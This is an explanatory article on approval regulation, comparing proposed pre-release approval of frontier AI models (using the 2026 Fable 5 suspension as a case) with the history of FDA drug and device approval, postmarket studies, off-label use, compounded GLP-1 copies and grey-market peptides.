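# Approval of new AI models before release, and enforcement against unapproved use

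## What does it mean to approve a product before release?

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a new product and give the results to a public authority, which may refuse to let the firm release it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates new aircraft designs. Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed the same for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its success would depend on whether an authority can judge a model as it judges a drug, and on what happens when people use unapproved products anyway.

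In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take its AI model Claude Fable 5 offline, although no law had required anyone to approve the model. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It disabled both models for every customer on the day of the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

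"Approve" was an odd word to choose, because the government's scheme was voluntary. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), inviting developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

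According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, a British government institute and private testers helped the company test Fable 5 before launch by attacking its protections, for thousands of hours in total. But no official had to approve the results. The US government later stopped the model under export law, and no rule tied that power to the tests.

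### Testing joined to a power of refusal

In *An FDA for AI?*, Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) base their definition of approval regulation on this connection between testing and permission. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether to allow all of that step, part of it or none. A rule with only one of these elements is not approval regulation. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results but gave no one the power to block a release.

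Carpenter and Ezell argue that each power makes the other stronger. A regulator that can refuse a product can also dictate how the firm tests it, because a firm that ignores the instructions will have nothing acceptable to submit. The regulator also tends to set a higher bar for launch than the firm would, so the firm runs more tests. Most of the system's cost comes from this testing rather than from the decision itself.

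Firms that keep releasing new products have a further reason to follow the rules. Drug companies earn more from new medicines than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich company needs the regulator's good opinion for its next product. That good opinion can improve the chance of approval and shorten the wait.

Required tests also help the authority by giving it evidence to support a refusal. That evidence is still useful after approval. For example, a medicine's label draws on the trials that preceded its approval. An authority that can refuse approval but cannot require tests has to rely on whatever evidence it receives. In June, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's protections. This is only Anthropic's account, but an agreed set of tests would at least narrow such a dispute.

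These arguments rest on formal models of regulation and on the history of the drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell explicitly take no position on whether approval has been the best policy even for medicines.

Other writers define approval differently. In *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI approval, a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it on the basis of experiments. The proposal therefore requires approval both before large-scale training of a model and before its deployment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defines approval regulation more loosely, as any government framework of licensing and certification that clears a product for development, production and marketing. Its examples include the FAA's type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, and the production certificate, which allows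 a maker to build copies of that design. This definition covers many ordinary permits. Carpenter and Ezell's definition is more useful for comparing regimes, because it makes clear what is missing when a regulator issues permits without tests or requires tests but cannot block a product.

The word "explicit" in *Certified Safe* matters because some authorities will always be short of staff, and the law must settle what happens when they fail to answer an application. US drug law has settled this in two different ways. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA stepped in, according to the agency's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. In 1962, Congress began requiring an affirmative decision. The current text of the statute, in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), forbids anyone to bring a new drug into interstate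 commerce unless an approval is in effect, so an unanswered application no longer allows a drug onto the market.

Tests on people, which come before a drug is approved for sale, can still begin without the FDA's explicit approval. Under the federal rule in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2025), a company may ship an experimental drug to the researchers named in its application thirty days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects before then. When the agency is overworked, a rule like this lets products through, whereas the 1962 rule delays them.

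### Other ways to control a product

Governments have lighter tools than approval, and they commonly use several at once. One is self-certification, which the US uses for cars, in contrast to aircraft. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards but doesn't certify vehicles. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), the maker certifies its own vehicles and must use "reasonable care" in doing so.

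In the European Union, many products need a CE mark, with which the maker declares that they meet EU rules. No central body gives permission to use the mark. For some products, the maker may do the assessment alone. For others, typically riskier ones such as medical devices, the law can require a check by a "notified body", as the European Union's *CE marking* page explains. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised. This check is closer to approval, because an outsider has to examine the product before sale.

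Licensing a firm is different from approving what it makes. NHTSA licenses firms in one small part of the car market. Companies that build replicas of cars at least 25 years old need the agency's approval as manufacturers, and may then produce vehicles that are exempt from the safety standards.

Registration requires less. A firm files its details with an office, which may or may not have the power to turn it away. New York's law on frontier AI models takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It will require large developers to file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate such a model there (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The statement covers the developer's offices, a contact person and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns five percent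 or more. These details, listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, are not evidence of how the model behaves.

A disclosure duty does produce such evidence, but the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to judge it. In California, developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, and companies may redact trade secrets, according to the law firm Steptoe in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

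Recall powers and liability apply after a product is released. The first US federal drug law, of 1906, allowed the government to inspect medicines on the market and remove them, but gave it no general power to block them before sale. Approval was added later, and the FDA can still withdraw a medicine it has approved. Liability law does not need a regulator to act. An injured person sues, a court decides who pays, and the prospect of paying gives the maker a reason to take care.

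| Form of control | Who produces the evidence | Who decides | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | The firm, in required tests | The regulator, for each product | No in the strict form; yes after a deadline in some schemes |
| Licensing of firms | The firm, about itself | The licensing authority, for each firm | Usually no |
| Self-certification | The maker; in some EU cases also an outside body | The maker, or the outside body where the law requires one | Yes |
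| Registration | The firm, about itself | No one, unless the office may refuse | Usually yes, once the firm has filed |
| Disclosure duty | The firm | No one before release | Yes, once the firm has published |
| Recall power | The authority, makers and users | The authority, after release | Yes, until the authority acts |
| Liability | The injured person and the maker | A court, after harm | Yes |

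In this table, the June 2026 order is closest to a recall, and Anthropic used the word "recalling" in its statement. Unlike a typical recall, the order restricted a class of people and left the model lawful for everyone else.

### Four departures from approval

Someone who goes outside an approval may do so in different ways, and an enforcer has to look in a different place for each.

The simplest violation is to supply an unapproved product, such as a slimming pill sold online that no regulator has assessed. The enforcer then looks for the maker or the seller. Refusing approval may not be enough to keep a product from the public. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that later proved to cause severe birth defects, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. Meanwhile, the company had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without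 the agency's knowledge. The FDA later identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to it.

An unapproved variant is a modified version of a product that satisfied the rules. For example, a cyclist who removes the speed limiter from an electric bicycle is riding a version that no one has assessed. The European Union warns that CE compliance may lapse when a buyer or a third party modifies a product after sale, and that the manufacturer may then bear no responsibility for it. The person who made the change may be a private individual, which is a difficulty for an authority that deals mainly with companies.

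In an unapproved use, the product itself is the same as the one the regulator approved. One example is off-label use, in which a doctor prescribes an approved medicine for an illness that the approval does not cover. Off-label use is not necessarily illegal, and inspecting the medicine will not reveal it.

Lastly, an unapproved person may use an approved product, even for an acceptable purpose, as when a teenager without a driving licence takes the family car to the shops.

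The Fable 5 order shows how easily restrictions on use, people and products can overlap. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about use, because someone had found a way to get past the model's protections and make it look for software flaws. The order applied to foreign nationals, but as a result the product was withdrawn from everyone.

### Models, weights and servers

Each of the four departures looks different in AI because a model of this kind consists largely of numbers, called weights, stored in files. A computer adjusts the weights during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

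A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Each law sets its own threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives California's as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, for models trained on broad data that can adapt to many kinds of task. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. The federal order of June 2026 bases its threshold on ability instead. Officials are to design classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can estimate computation before training begins, but officials can test ability only once there is a working model.

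California's count includes later fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Fine-tuning may make a model better at legal drafting or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. It is the most common way to produce an unapproved variant of an AI model.

Safeguards are the training, input and output filters, and access rules meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They can matter as much as the weights. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of them lifted. An approval that covered only the weights would treat them as one product, though they carry different risks.

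Anthropic suspects that no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards. It said its approach with Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, monitor use, and keep customers' data for 30 days to allow investigation.

That kind of monitoring is possible because Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning its weights stay on servers the company controls. Customers send requests over the internet, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically. The company's servers run the model and return the answers. Since every answer depends on those servers, the company can end all use by refusing requests. According to Anthropic, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline that day. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost access at the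 same moment.

With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the files, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines without further contact with the developer. Taking down the download page prevents new downloads from that page but doesn't remove existing copies, which their owners can easily duplicate. After the thalidomide disaster, the FDA mounted a nationwide effort to recover all remaining supplies of the drug, but those supplies were finite. To recall a set of weights, an authority would have to find every holder and be sure that each had deleted every copy. Any holder could also fine-tune away the safeguards, and the developer would have no log of what people did with the result.

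Carpenter and Ezell observe that regulators can in practice reverse a medicine's approval because they have the power to remove it. Approval of a hosted model is also reversible, but permission to publish weights is close to final. Theft can release weights just as irreversibly before regulators have made any decision. An abandoned drug in a laboratory endangers few people, but a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights has the whole product. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to begin with the training run or the data centre.

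## How are new medicines and medical devices approved?

The FDA's control over a medicine begins long before it goes on sale. A company must notify the agency before giving an experimental drug to its first human volunteer, and the agency can stop the trial. Congress built up these powers between 1906 and 1962, mostly in response to deaths and injuries. Over the same decades, researchers developed methods for testing whether a drug works, without which a legal requirement for proof would have achieved little.

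### From seizing bad medicines to refusing them

To take a medicine off the market under the 1906 law, officials had to prove that its label was false and misleading, as Meadows explains in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (2006). In a 1911 case about a worthless cancer remedy, the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not false claims about what it could cure.

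Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only where the seller intended to defraud the buyer, so prosecutors had to prove what the seller believed. In the 1930s the government brought a case against Banbar, a horsetail extract sold for diabetes. Some diabetics were giving up insulin for it. The seller produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with their writers' death certificates but still lost, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*.

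Doctors had meanwhile set up a private system of approval. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association charged manufacturers a fee to evaluate their drugs. The association's journal accepted advertisements only for drugs with the council's seal, but companies could still sell drugs without it. The council wanted evidence from trials in patients, but it had no money to run them and no authority to demand them.

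A disaster in 1937 changed the law. The S.E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early drug against bacterial infections, without first testing it in animals or people. The solvent was a poison related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA needed its entire field force to retrieve the remaining bottles. It had legal grounds to do so only because the name "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, when it contained none.

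The 1938 Act made companies submit evidence of safety before marketing a new drug. Officials could delay a drug by asking for more data, or refuse it if the tests were inadequate. If they missed their deadline, the drug could go on sale anyway. The Act did not require proof that a drug worked, but officials partly made up for this by treating worthless remedies for cancer and diabetes as "unsafe".

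### How the science caught up

Good evidence that a drug worked was rare in any case. One of the trials that set the standard was a British test of streptomycin against tuberculosis. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, so the statistician A. Bradford Hill and his colleagues randomly assigned patients to receive it or go without. Random assignment kept doctors from choosing their healthier patients for the new treatment, which would have made it look better than it was. The results appeared in 1948, but in 1951 one expert estimated that 45 percent of clinical trials still had no comparison group.

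The material that companies sent to the FDA could be worse. William Goodrich, once the agency's chief counsel, recalled that company doctors gave samples to local physicians and asked what they thought of the drug. A physician might write back that he had tried it on eight patients and they "all got along fine", and the company would submit his letter as scientific evidence.

In 1962, after the thalidomide scandal, Congress required "substantial evidence" that a drug does what its maker claims. That requirement alone was fairly weak, since the drug didn't have to be better than existing ones and the evidence didn't have to convince everyone. According to Junod, the law's real strength came from a late compromise that required the evidence to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Congress defined neither term, leaving scientists to work out what they meant.

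The requirement to prove effectiveness also applied to drugs already on sale. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess the effectiveness of 4,000 drugs that had been marketed since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, according to an FDA chronology. When the agency tried to remove the drugs that failed, courts blocked its first attempts, and it faced a possible formal hearing for every drug. In 1970 it issued rules that defined a well-controlled study and denied a hearing to any company that could not offer positive results from at least two clinical studies. By the end of 1971 it had ruled on dozens of requests for hearings and found none that justified one. Written rules let the agency enforce a scientific standard across a whole market, which it had failed to do by arguing drug by drug.

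### A drug's path to the market

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then files an investigational new drug application, which is formally a request for an exemption from the ban on unapproved drugs. According to *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, the company must describe the drug's composition, source and manufacture, explain how it will use the drug in patients, and provide animal results showing that human tests would be reasonably safe. Before 1962, a company could distribute experimental drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as it labelled them experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

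Besides satisfying the FDA, the company needs approval from an institutional review board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists that protects research participants. Each investigator signs a commitment to follow the agreed plan, tell participants that the drug is experimental, and report harmful effects to the company.

Human testing usually has three phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, generally in people who don't have the disease. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, with phase III trials usually the largest. The FDA defined these phases in regulations in 1963. According to Carpenter and Ezell, cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape the agency's view of testing in stages. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail, so the final application rarely surprises the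 agency.

That application contains the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA staff use it to decide whether the company may sell the drug, and they may also consult outside experts at public meetings.

Approval doesn't end the testing, because trials miss rare harms. For example, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a one-in-four chance of appearing even once among 3,000 trial participants. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm from companies, doctors and patients, and it often requires further trials. When it finds an important new risk, it usually adds a warning to the label. Sometimes it restricts the drug's use, and in rare cases the drug leaves the market.

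The maker of a generic drug must show that it delivers the same amount of active ingredient to the bloodstream over the same length of time as the original, but doesn't have to repeat the original trials.

### Devices, and software that keeps changing

Similarity to an older product matters even more for medical devices. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most devices in the lowest class, such as elastic bandages, need no application before sale. The others have three main routes to approval or clearance: 510(k) clearance, De Novo authorisation and premarket approval (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*).

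- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker has to show the equivalence, and often needs no new trial in patients.
- **De Novo authorisation** is for a new type of device that carries low or moderate risk and has no older equivalent.
- **Premarket approval** is for the highest class, which includes replacement heart valves. The maker must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, so this route is the closest to drug approval.

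Clearance by similarity spares companies and patients a lot of repeated testing. But if each device only has to resemble the one before it, small differences can accumulate until the newest has little in common with any device that researchers tested thoroughly.

Software is hard to fit into any of these routes because makers keep changing it, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. For devices that use AI, the FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes as part of its original application. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once it has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. Changes that the plan doesn't cover may still need a new application.

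Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. The company expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan covers retraining the software on images from them and lists the tests the retrained version must pass. The company can then update the software when the scanners arrive. If it later wants the software to check for tumours too, it will probably have to go back to the FDA.

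The FDA published a draft of its policy on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It issued the current text in August 2025. The plans can address unapproved variants, but only for changes that a maker can foresee and knows how to test.

### Two ways to be wrong

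A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a good one. Better tests reduce both errors, but with a given set of tests, a stricter review approves fewer harmful products and delays more good ones.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 new products are harmful. The review catches 8 of them and wrongly holds back 9 of the other 90.

| | Harmful products | Safe products |
|---|---|---|
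| The regulator holds back | 8 | 9 |
| The regulator approves | 2 | 81 |

More than half of the products that the regulator holds back are safe, even though it judges most of both the safe and harmful products correctly, because safe products are much more common. A stricter regulator might catch 90 percent of the harmful products but wrongly hold back 20 percent of the safe ones. It would then approve one harmful product instead of two, and hold back 18 safe ones instead of nine.

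Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the product. Delaying a new headache pill does patients very little harm when pharmacies already sell several that work. A delay of a few months matters a great deal if the drug treats a cancer that kills within a year.

The public is also much more likely to notice when an agency approves a harmful drug than when it delays a useful one. Thalidomide's victims were named and photographed, while someone who dies waiting for a useful drug to be approved is counted as another death from the disease. An agency that responds to criticism will therefore tend to be too cautious, although companies and organised patients press it to be less so.

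The errors are difficult to measure. One common measure is the number of drugs withdrawn after approval, which averaged only 1.5 a year in the United States between 1993 and 2006, according to *A defense of surgical procedures regulation*. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a harmful drug may stay on sale with a stronger warning, or nobody may connect it with the harm. The count also leaves out good drugs that were delayed or that companies gave up on.

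FDA officials accepted part of the complaint about delay. Janet Woodcock, who had directed the agency's drug centre, told Meadows that people had long praised the quality of the reviews but criticised their slowness. In 1992 Congress made drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review. The agency increased its reviewing staff by 60 percent and accepted deadlines, including a target of ten months for new drug applications by 2002. Woodcock said the agency had met or beaten almost all of its goals.

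The fees give companies leverage over the FDA. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies whose products it reviews.

Faster reviews also leave most of the waiting time unchanged. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, studied the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Drugs on a faster route took a median of 5.1 years to reach approval, compared with 7.5 years for the others, according to a law firm's summary, *Delays Between Post Marketing Studies and FDA Approvals*. The FDA doesn't assign drugs to these routes at random, so the route may not explain the whole gap. But development takes years and the target for review is ten months, so saving a lot of time means asking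 for less evidence before approval.

### Approving on less evidence

The FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases since 1992. A company may rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In return, it must confirm the benefit after the drug is on sale.

For decades the FDA had generally expected two convincing trials for a new drug. In February 2026 Commissioner Marty Makary and his colleague Vinay Prasad announced in a medical journal that one trial with supporting evidence would now be the default. They estimated that a single trial costs between $30 million and $150 million, and argued that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one. Richard Pazdur, who had recently left as head of the drug centre, said the change and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving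 (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026).

The FDA's one-trial policy may change practice less than the debate about it suggests. Congress explicitly allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence in 1997, and 66 percent of the new molecular entities that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024 relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that the more important shift was in who has to justify the number of trials. Companies used to argue that one trial was enough, but under the new policy the FDA would have to explain why it wanted a second.

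It isn't clear whether the policy will survive. The agency issued draft guidance in June 2026 on how companies can rely on one trial, but the draft isn't binding. Lawyers disagree about whether it makes one trial the default. Latham & Watkins reads it that way in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), but Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no such default. Makary and Prasad have both left the agency. By December Sara Brenner was leading the FDA as acting commissioner for the second time, and some analysts expected no permanent head before the end of President Trump's term, according to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026). A company planning a trial lasting several years has to guess which standard will apply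 when the trial ends.

### Do companies finish the studies they promise?

Approving a drug on less evidence is easier to defend if the missing evidence arrives later, but for a long time much of it did not. In 2007, companies had not started 911 of the studies they had promised at approval, or 71 percent of those outstanding, according to MM+M's *71% of promised postmarketing commitments aren’t started* (2008). Some may not yet have been due, but the share was the same as the year before. Also in 2007, Congress gave the FDA authority to order more safety studies after approval.

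The drugs approved in 2008 came with 85 such commitments, and companies had not fulfilled 50 of them by January 2013, according to the law firm's account of Moore and Furberg's results. During annual reviews of its backlog of 1,553 studies, the FDA found that its count had missed four studies and included one duplicate.

Newer completion figures are much better. A study by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues covered 370 drugs the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023. Companies owed 88 safety or efficacy trials on 59 of these drugs and had completed 76 of the trials, or 86 percent, by the end of 2023, as Al-Faruque reports in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026). Comparing these figures with the older ones may overstate the improvement, since the study counted only trials, while the older totals covered study commitments in general.

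The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's power peaks just before a product enters the market and drops significantly afterwards. The older figures fit that view. A company must run trials before it can sell a new drug. Once the drug is approved, the company is already earning money from it, and a disappointing trial result could reduce sales. The agency can threaten to withdraw the drug, but carrying out the threat would take it away from patients who may depend on it.

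Finishing a trial doesn't guarantee that doctors will hear about it. A 2019 study found that only about half of the trials companies had committed to run were published in peer-reviewed journals (Mezher, 2019, *Study: Just Half of Postmarketing Commitment Trials are Published*). Siebert and colleagues, who also counted results posted on the government's trial register, found results for 88 percent of completed trials. The share was 94 percent for trials of whether a drug works and 75 percent for trials of whether it is safe.

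## What happens when medicines and related products are sold or used without approval?

The FDA controls which drugs companies may sell, but once a drug is on the market, a doctor can legally prescribe it to any patient for any illness. Others who bypass the approval system have less legal protection. Pharmacies have copied brand-name weight-loss drugs for millions of patients, websites sell injections that nobody has properly tested, and ordinary shops sell thousands of unauthorised e-cigarettes. The FDA has acted against all three, with mixed results at best.

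### Off-label prescribing

Off-label use is lawful because US drug law governs how manufacturers market drugs and leaves medical practice to doctors. The Supreme Court has called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of that arrangement, according to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*. However, companies may not directly promote an off-label use, as Dartmouth (2006) noted in a press release.

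*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 survey of American doctors to examine the diagnoses for which they had prescribed 160 common drugs. It classed each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. About 21 percent of prescriptions were off-label, and 73 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all prescriptions for these drugs, had little or no support.

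The off-label share was as high as 46 percent for heart drugs and for anticonvulsants. Psychiatric drugs had the weakest evidence, with strong support for only 4 percent of their off-label use.

These figures are 25 years old, but researchers still cite them because there are few comprehensive measurements, as *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* explains. The same paper cites a study by Berger and colleagues, which found that off-label use made up as much as 43 percent of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval. Estimates for cancer therapies range from 50 to 75 percent, and in one large study 62 percent of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription, according to *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*. Chinese studies from 2021 to 2024 put the off-label share of prescriptions anywhere from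 under 3 percent to 62 percent, according to *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*, so a national average does not reliably indicate the rate at a particular clinic.

High rates of off-label prescribing to children can reflect a lack of approved drugs rather than careless doctors. Researchers have historically kept children and pregnant women out of drug trials, so many drugs are not approved for them, and a doctor may have to choose between an off-label drug and no drug at all. Doctors also prescribe off-label drugs when the approved ones have failed.

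But off-label prescribing is a bad way to find out whether a drug works. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out that a doctor who tries a drug on a few patients may not see enough cases to tell a real effect from a placebo effect, or from patients getting better on their own. The manufacturer could run a proper trial, but it has less reason to once the drug is selling, as is also true of the studies that companies promise at approval. So approval provides good evidence about a drug's first use and much less about the uses that doctors add later.

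### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic and Wegovy, and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Both drugs treat diabetes and obesity, and they are known as GLP-1 drugs after a gut hormone they imitate. In 2022 the manufacturers could not keep up with demand, and the FDA declared a shortage. This allowed compounding pharmacies to make copies.

A compounding pharmacy prepares medicines to order, for example by turning a pill into a liquid for someone who can't swallow. Regulators inspect its premises but don't review the medicines it makes. Ordinarily it may not regularly, or in "inordinate amounts", make what is "essentially a copy" of a drug that patients can already buy. The shortage suspended that limit, and the copies drew millions of patients because they were much cheaper, according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper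 GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*

The FDA took months to end the exemption. It removed tirzepatide from its shortage list in October 2024. The Outsourcing Facilities Association, a trade group, sued, calling the decision "reckless" and "arbitrary", and the agency agreed to reconsider. In December it confirmed that the shortage was over but gave compounders another 60 to 90 days, as Pharma Manufacturing's *Shortage of Lilly’s blockbuster drugs Mounjaro, Zepbound is resolved* reported. The semaglutide shortage ended in February 2025.

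The larger compounders, which hold federal licences, then mostly stopped making copies. Smaller pharmacies with state licences carried on, but altered the dose or added a vitamin. They relied on a provision that a changed version does not count as a copy if the prescriber determines that the change makes a significant difference for the individual patient.

In April 2026 the FDA warned that semaglutide mixed with vitamin B12 might still be "essentially a copy". According to National Law Review's *Not Joking Around* (2026), it also repeated an older promise not to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions a month for such a copy. That limit lets a pharmacist serve an occasional patient with unusual needs but is far too low to support a business.

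Most of the FDA's enforcement dealt with advertising. The agency sent roughly 80 warning letters and 40 milder ones in September 2025, then 30 warning letters in March 2026 and 25 in June, according to National Law Review's *FDA's Focus Returns to Compounding and Telehealth* (2026). Most went to telehealth companies, which connect patients with prescribers online. These letters objected to claims such as calling a compounded drug a "generic" version of an approved one, so a company can comply by rewriting its website.

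In 2025 the agency also set up an import alert for GLP-1 ingredients, with a "green list" of foreign manufacturers it had vetted. Customs can hold ingredients from any other manufacturer at the border without examining them.

The fastest result came in February 2026, after the telehealth company Hims & Hers launched a compounded GLP-1 pill. The brand manufacturer sued, and the health department referred the company to the Justice Department. The next day, the FDA announced that it would restrict ingredients for mass-marketed copies. Hims & Hers withdrew the pill soon after, according to *FDA's Makary Declares Upcoming Crackdown On GLP-1 Claims, Importation* (Ravitz, 2026).

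The FDA moved more slowly against Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston. Inspectors visited in November 2025, and the agency sent its warning letter ten months later, on 18 September 2026. The letter was the first time the FDA had taken a position on how to distinguish personalised medicine from mass copying. Some of Empower's orders had no statement from a prescriber that the patient needed a different version, and others had identical statements across many records. The FDA concluded from this and from the volume of production that the differences were "pretextual", meaning an excuse for copying.

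Empower said it had already fixed many of the problems, but it still listed both drugs on its website on 24 September, according to BioSpace's *FDA slams GLP-1 compounder over risk of contaminating drugs ‘with filth’*. A warning letter gives only the agency's view of the facts and the law, which no court has ruled on. Darshan Kulkarni, a pharmacy lawyer, told CBS News that compounders were more likely to find new ways to describe their products as different than to stop making them immediately. *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that speakers at a health industry conference in November were still arguing over whether the copies widen access or put patients at risk.

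The risk is real, though nobody has measured how common it is. The FDA wrote in a January 2026 warning letter, *Boothwyn Pharmacy, LLC*, that a Pennsylvania pharmacy had distributed compounded tirzepatide that failed sterility testing. The pharmacy recalled the affected products and stopped making sterile GLP-1 drugs, but within about six weeks of the recall it told the FDA it intended to resume.

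### Peptides sold "for research use"

GLP-1 drugs are peptides, short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Wellness clinics and influencers promote other peptides for healing injuries, building muscle or slowing ageing. The FDA has not approved these peptides, and no one has put them through large, rigorous trials in people. A 2026 review of one of the most popular, BPC-157, found only three human studies of its use for injuries and tissue repair, with 30 people in all.

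In 2023 the FDA put a group of these peptides into a category that effectively stopped compounding pharmacies from making them. Users then turned to a grey market, often supplied from overseas, according to NPR's *FDA scientists flag concerns with peptides, the trendy molecules RFK Jr. supports* (2026). Online sellers label the vials "for research use only" so they can claim they aren't selling medicines.

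No good figures exist for the size of this market. Gounder (2026), a physician and journalist, writes in *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof* that thousands of Americans take BPC-157 and that almost all of them buy it from such sellers. According to NDTV's *US Government Allows Wider Use Of Injectable Peptides Despite Safety Concerns*, Wall Street analysts think the peptide market could be worth more than $2 billion, but that is a guess about its potential.

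Somewhat more is known about quality. Gounder describes an analysis of about 6,400 samples that buyers and sellers had sent to a testing laboratory. In more than a third, the dose differed from the label by over 10 percent. The samples were not random, so the true share could be higher or lower. Sellers who pay for tests may be more careful, and buyers may send in vials they already suspect. University of Iowa scientists tested one vial, which a CBS journalist had bought in a Brooklyn corner shop, and found filler and bacteria but no peptide.

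Harm is also difficult to trace. In 2025, two women needed ventilators after injections that included unnamed peptides at an anti-ageing festival in Las Vegas. Nevada's pharmacy board could not work out why they had fallen ill, and its investigators could not obtain the product to test it.

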